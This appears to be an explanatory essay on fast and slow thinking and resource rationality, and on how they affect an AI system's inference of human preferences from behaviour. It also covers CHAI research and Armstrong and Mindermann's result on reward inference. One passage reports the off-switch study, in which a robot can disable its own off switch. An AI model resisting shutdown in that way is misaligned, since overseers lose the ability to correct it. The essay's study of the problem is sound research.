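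Under this argument, errors are excusable if avoiding them would have taken too much time or effort, but a poor choice of system is not. A driver who goes home by habit is using the right system on an ordinary evening, but the wrong one if they know about the errand and still miss the turning. In their 2017 article, Lieder and Griffiths similarly argue that whether most heuristics are rational depends on when people use them. In their gambling experiment, people still looked at payoffs on 19% of problems after practice, although the best policy was to look at none.

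Some errors have little to do with saving effort. When the world fails to end on the day a cult has predicted, some members believe its teachings more strongly than before. A mind short of time might ignore the evidence or respond to it too weakly, but it would have no obvious reason to become more convinced.

Philosophers also question whether using limited resources well is enough to make someone rational. *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality* (2020), a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, accepts their approach as a way to study the mind but rejects it as a standard for judging how rational people are. *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* makes a similar objection about beliefs. A person may have had good reason not to spend longer on a question and still hold a belief the evidence does not support.

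## What can the model add to AI that learns human preferences?

An AI system that works for people needs some idea of what they want. Reward inference means working this out from what they do. Computer scientists usually call it inverse reinforcement learning, because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. A system that simply copied people would repeat their mistakes. For example, if a driver missed the turning for the shop, a navigation assistant that copied the driver would miss it too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that researchers often prefer to learn the reward when a system has to outperform people or work in new surroundings.

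To get from behaviour to reward, the system needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one, called Boltzmann rationality or noisy rationality, is that people choose better options exponentially more often:

P(a) = exp(β · u(a)) / Σ_b exp(β · u(b)).

Here u(a) is the value of option a to the person, and the sum runs over all available options. β measures how reliably the person chooses the best option. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is large they pick the best option almost every time. With two options, the odds of choosing A over B are exp(β · [u(A) − u(B)]), so each extra unit of value in A multiplies the odds by exp(β).

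This assumption allows for mistakes but treats them as random. Someone who repeats the same mistake therefore appears to want the result, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this distorts the inferred preferences. People who act by habit can easily repeat mistakes in this way.

### Mistaking a habit for a preference

In an example with made-up numbers, a person chooses between A, the habitual option, and B. Their fast system picks A nine times in ten, regardless of which option they prefer. Their slow system picks the option they prefer nine times in ten. An AI system starts with even odds on which option the person prefers, then sees them make one choice.

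| Which system made the choice | Chance the person prefers A, after choosing A | Chance the person prefers B, after choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 90% | 90% |
| Fast | 50% | 50% |
| Either, with equal probability | 64% | 83% |

Choosing A is good evidence that someone prefers A if the slow system made the choice, because 90% of people who prefer A would choose it and only 10% of people who prefer B would. It is no evidence if the fast system made the choice, because both groups would then choose A equally often. When either system could have acted, people who prefer A still choose A 90% of the time, while people who prefer B choose A 50% of the time. The chance that someone who chose A prefers it is therefore 90/140, or 64%. Choosing B is stronger evidence of preference because habit seldom leads to B.

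The errors grow with repetition. Suppose a person acts entirely by habit and chooses A nine times and B once. An AI system that attributes every choice to the slow system will multiply the odds that the person prefers A by nine for each A and divide them by nine for the B. The odds will reach about 43 million to one, although the ten choices contain no evidence of what the person prefers. Assuming that people are less reliable only slows the error down. Even if the AI's model assumes that people pick what they prefer just 60% of the time, the odds still reach about 26 to one.

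An AI can also miss a preference. If someone chooses A five times and B five times, this suggests under the Boltzmann formula that they value the two equally. But if their fast and slow systems are equally likely to make each choice, the same record makes it more than 99% likely that they prefer B, since someone who preferred A would choose B only one time in ten.

Similar errors could affect chatbots, which developers often train on people's ratings of answers. A hurried rater may favour the longer answer out of habit, and the chatbot may then learn to give longer answers than people want.

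### Using stakes and time

Knowing that people have two systems helps only if the AI system can estimate which one acted. The work of Milli, Lieder and Griffiths suggests how to do this, because in their model a person uses the slow system when the expected improvement is worth the extra thought. An AI system could include this in its predictions by writing

P(a | u, s) = Σₘ P(m | u, s) · P(a | u, m),

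where s is the situation and m is the cognitive system that makes the choice. In the illustration, suppose the slow system makes 90% of choices when the stakes are high and 10% when they are low. Choosing A then makes a preference for A 83% likely at high stakes but only 52% likely at low stakes. The AI system should learn a lot from how someone chooses a house and very little from which supermarket queue they join.

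Some evidence supports tying the amount of thought to the stakes in this way. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2022), in *Modeling Human Behavior Part II*, describe an experiment in which 200 people chose between gambles and could look up information before deciding. The researchers modelled each choice as a series of mental steps, each carrying a penalty. When little was at stake and the outcomes were about equally likely, the best policy was to choose at random. When one outcome was much more likely than the others, it was often best to consider only that one. High stakes justified more time and effort. The participants' behaviour fitted these predictions.

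Response times are another clue, since a quick choice is more likely to come from the fast system. A slow choice is harder to interpret because the person may have a lot at stake or may find the options almost equally good, and these imply different preferences.

An AI system can learn about a person's preferences even from a decision not to think. In the earlier example of the drive home, habit was worth 9 and planning was worth 6 plus the value of the milk, so planning is better only when the milk is worth more than 3. If a driver went straight home, a system that ignored the effort of thinking would infer that the driver had no use for milk. A system that accounted for that effort would infer only that the milk was worth less than 3 to the driver, and might offer directions to the shop to save the driver the effort of planning.

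This inference holds only if the driver remembered the errand and chose well between habit and planning. A driver who forgot may still want the milk very much. How much is at stake for a person also depends on what they want, so the AI system has to estimate the stakes and the preferences together, using whatever it knows about similar people and situations.

### Research at the Center for Human-Compatible AI

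Griffiths and Milli both have ties to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley group that studies how to build AI systems that benefit people. CHAI's *Our People* page lists Griffiths as a faculty member and Milli as a former doctoral student, there from 2017 to 2022. Its *Research* page lists both the 2017 conference paper and the later article under "Models of bounded or imperfect rationality", separately from the papers on value alignment and inverse reinforcement learning. In the article's abstract, Milli and colleagues present their result as an explanation of human thinking and do not mention AI alignment.

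Mistaken confidence nevertheless matters to CHAI's main programme, which is to build AI systems that are uncertain about their objectives and therefore defer to people. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at CHAI studied a simplified problem in which a robot can disable its own off switch. They showed that the robot is more likely to let a person turn it off if it is uncertain how good the outcomes would be. A robot that mistook ten habitual choices for overwhelming evidence would lose that uncertainty.

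Milli also wrote *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), with Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, about when a robot should follow orders. Armstrong and Mindermann cite it for the point that an AI system with a wrong model of what people want can make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

A robot can also be wrong about why people act as they do. Jaime Fisac and colleagues at CHAI modelled a person who chooses actions partly to teach the robot, and CHAI reports that robots built on this model appear to collaborate better. Someone who is just doing a task provides different evidence. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Milli and Dragan analysed what happens when a robot mistakes one kind of person for the other. An AI system makes a comparable mistake when it takes a habit for a considered choice.

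Rohin Shah and colleagues took another approach in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early version as a promising first try. The system starts by assuming that the person is noisily rational, then adjusts its model of how they plan to fit their systematic mistakes. This approach needs no theory of fast and slow thinking, but it assumes that people are fairly close to noisily rational, which may not be true of someone who acts mostly by habit.

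Griffiths has co-written papers on clues that could show how much someone thought. One, with Vael Gates, Frederick Callaway and Mark Ho (2021), models how people use response times to infer one another's preferences. Another, with Evan Russek and Callaway (2023), is about inferring preferences from where people look.

Researchers also apply metareasoning to AI systems themselves. At CHAI, Justin Svegliato has used it to help autonomous systems recover from unexpected problems and to improve anytime planning. An anytime planner can stop at any moment with a usable plan, but it usually finds a better one if it continues, so it has to decide whether the likely improvement is worth the delay. A designer could let it choose any stopping time or give it a few fixed settings, such as a quick plan and a thorough one. If choosing among many settings takes significant computation, the argument for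 having few cognitive systems applies to the planner too.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

A better model of human thinking can help an AI system interpret behaviour, but the system cannot get that model from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the person's goals into actions, biases included. They show that even an exact description of what the person would do in every situation does not rule out any reward function, because each one can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces the same behaviour.

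A driver who goes straight home every evening may want to get home and be good at planning, or may want nothing and follow a fixed routine. Perhaps the driver values each turning for its own sake and takes whichever is most rewarding at that moment. The driver could even hate being at home but be so bad at choosing that they always do what they like least. Watching more evenings won't rule out any of these explanations. Whatever the AI system does to help, its loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function.

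Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit, doesn't rule out the strange ones that most people would dismiss as far-fetched. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. In any reasonable programming language, a short program can build the strange explanations directly from the behaviour, so they are among the simplest that fit. Reversing both the goals and the planner also adds very little length, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish someone who pursues what they want from someone who perfectly pursues the opposite of what they want.

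Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the strange ones. It has to include the exact strength of every bias, such as how much more an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. It also depends on judgments about what counts as rational, which differ between cultures and can change when a person reconsiders. They conclude that an AI system needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about goals or planning that it cannot learn by observation.

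Resource rationality could be one of these assumptions, although Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that it solves the problem. They say it seems extremely difficult to use in practice and wrongly treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. The second objection is strong if evolution produced the two systems, but weaker if people develop and tune their ways of thinking through experience, as Lieder and Griffiths believe they partly do. Those ways of thinking can then reflect what each person finds rewarding.

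Resource rationality would rule out some of the strange explanations. A mind that used its resources well would not always choose what it liked least, and a person who wanted nothing would not spend effort on planning. But it would not rule out a driver who valued each turning for its own sake, or one who wanted nothing and followed an effortless routine, because both would be making perfect use of limited resources. An AI system would still need assumptions about what people are likely to want and independent measurements of how much effort thinking takes.

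Economists have shown how much an observer can recover once such assumptions are in place. In Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, the probability of choosing option x from a set S is

ρ(x, S) = (1 − α) · w(x) / Σ_y w(y) + α · 1[x is the best option in S].

The slow system acts with probability α and always picks the best option. Otherwise the fast system picks each option with probability proportional to its w, which measures how attractive or noticeable the option is and may have little to do with what the person wants. If people choose this way, Masatlioglu and Vu prove that an observer can work out α, w and the person's order of preference from choices among two and three options.

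A made-up case shows how the third option helps. A person offered only A and B chooses B 62.5% of the time. When C is also available, they choose A 30% of the time, B 10% and C 60%. Under the model, this pattern arises if the person likes C best and B second, but A is the most eye-catching. The slow system picks B when C is absent and C when it is available, so B loses most of its share, while A keeps most of the share it gets from the fast system.

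This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the equation already assumes that slow thinking serves the person's preferences. Masatlioglu and Vu also tested the model on earlier data about choices between sooner and later rewards, and it outperformed several standard models, including logit, the economists' name for the Boltzmann formula. The basic model, however, assumes two systems and the same probability of slow thinking at all stakes, so it doesn't use Milli, Lieder and Griffiths' explanation of when people deliberate. Masatlioglu and Vu also develop a version in which that probability varies with the set of options.
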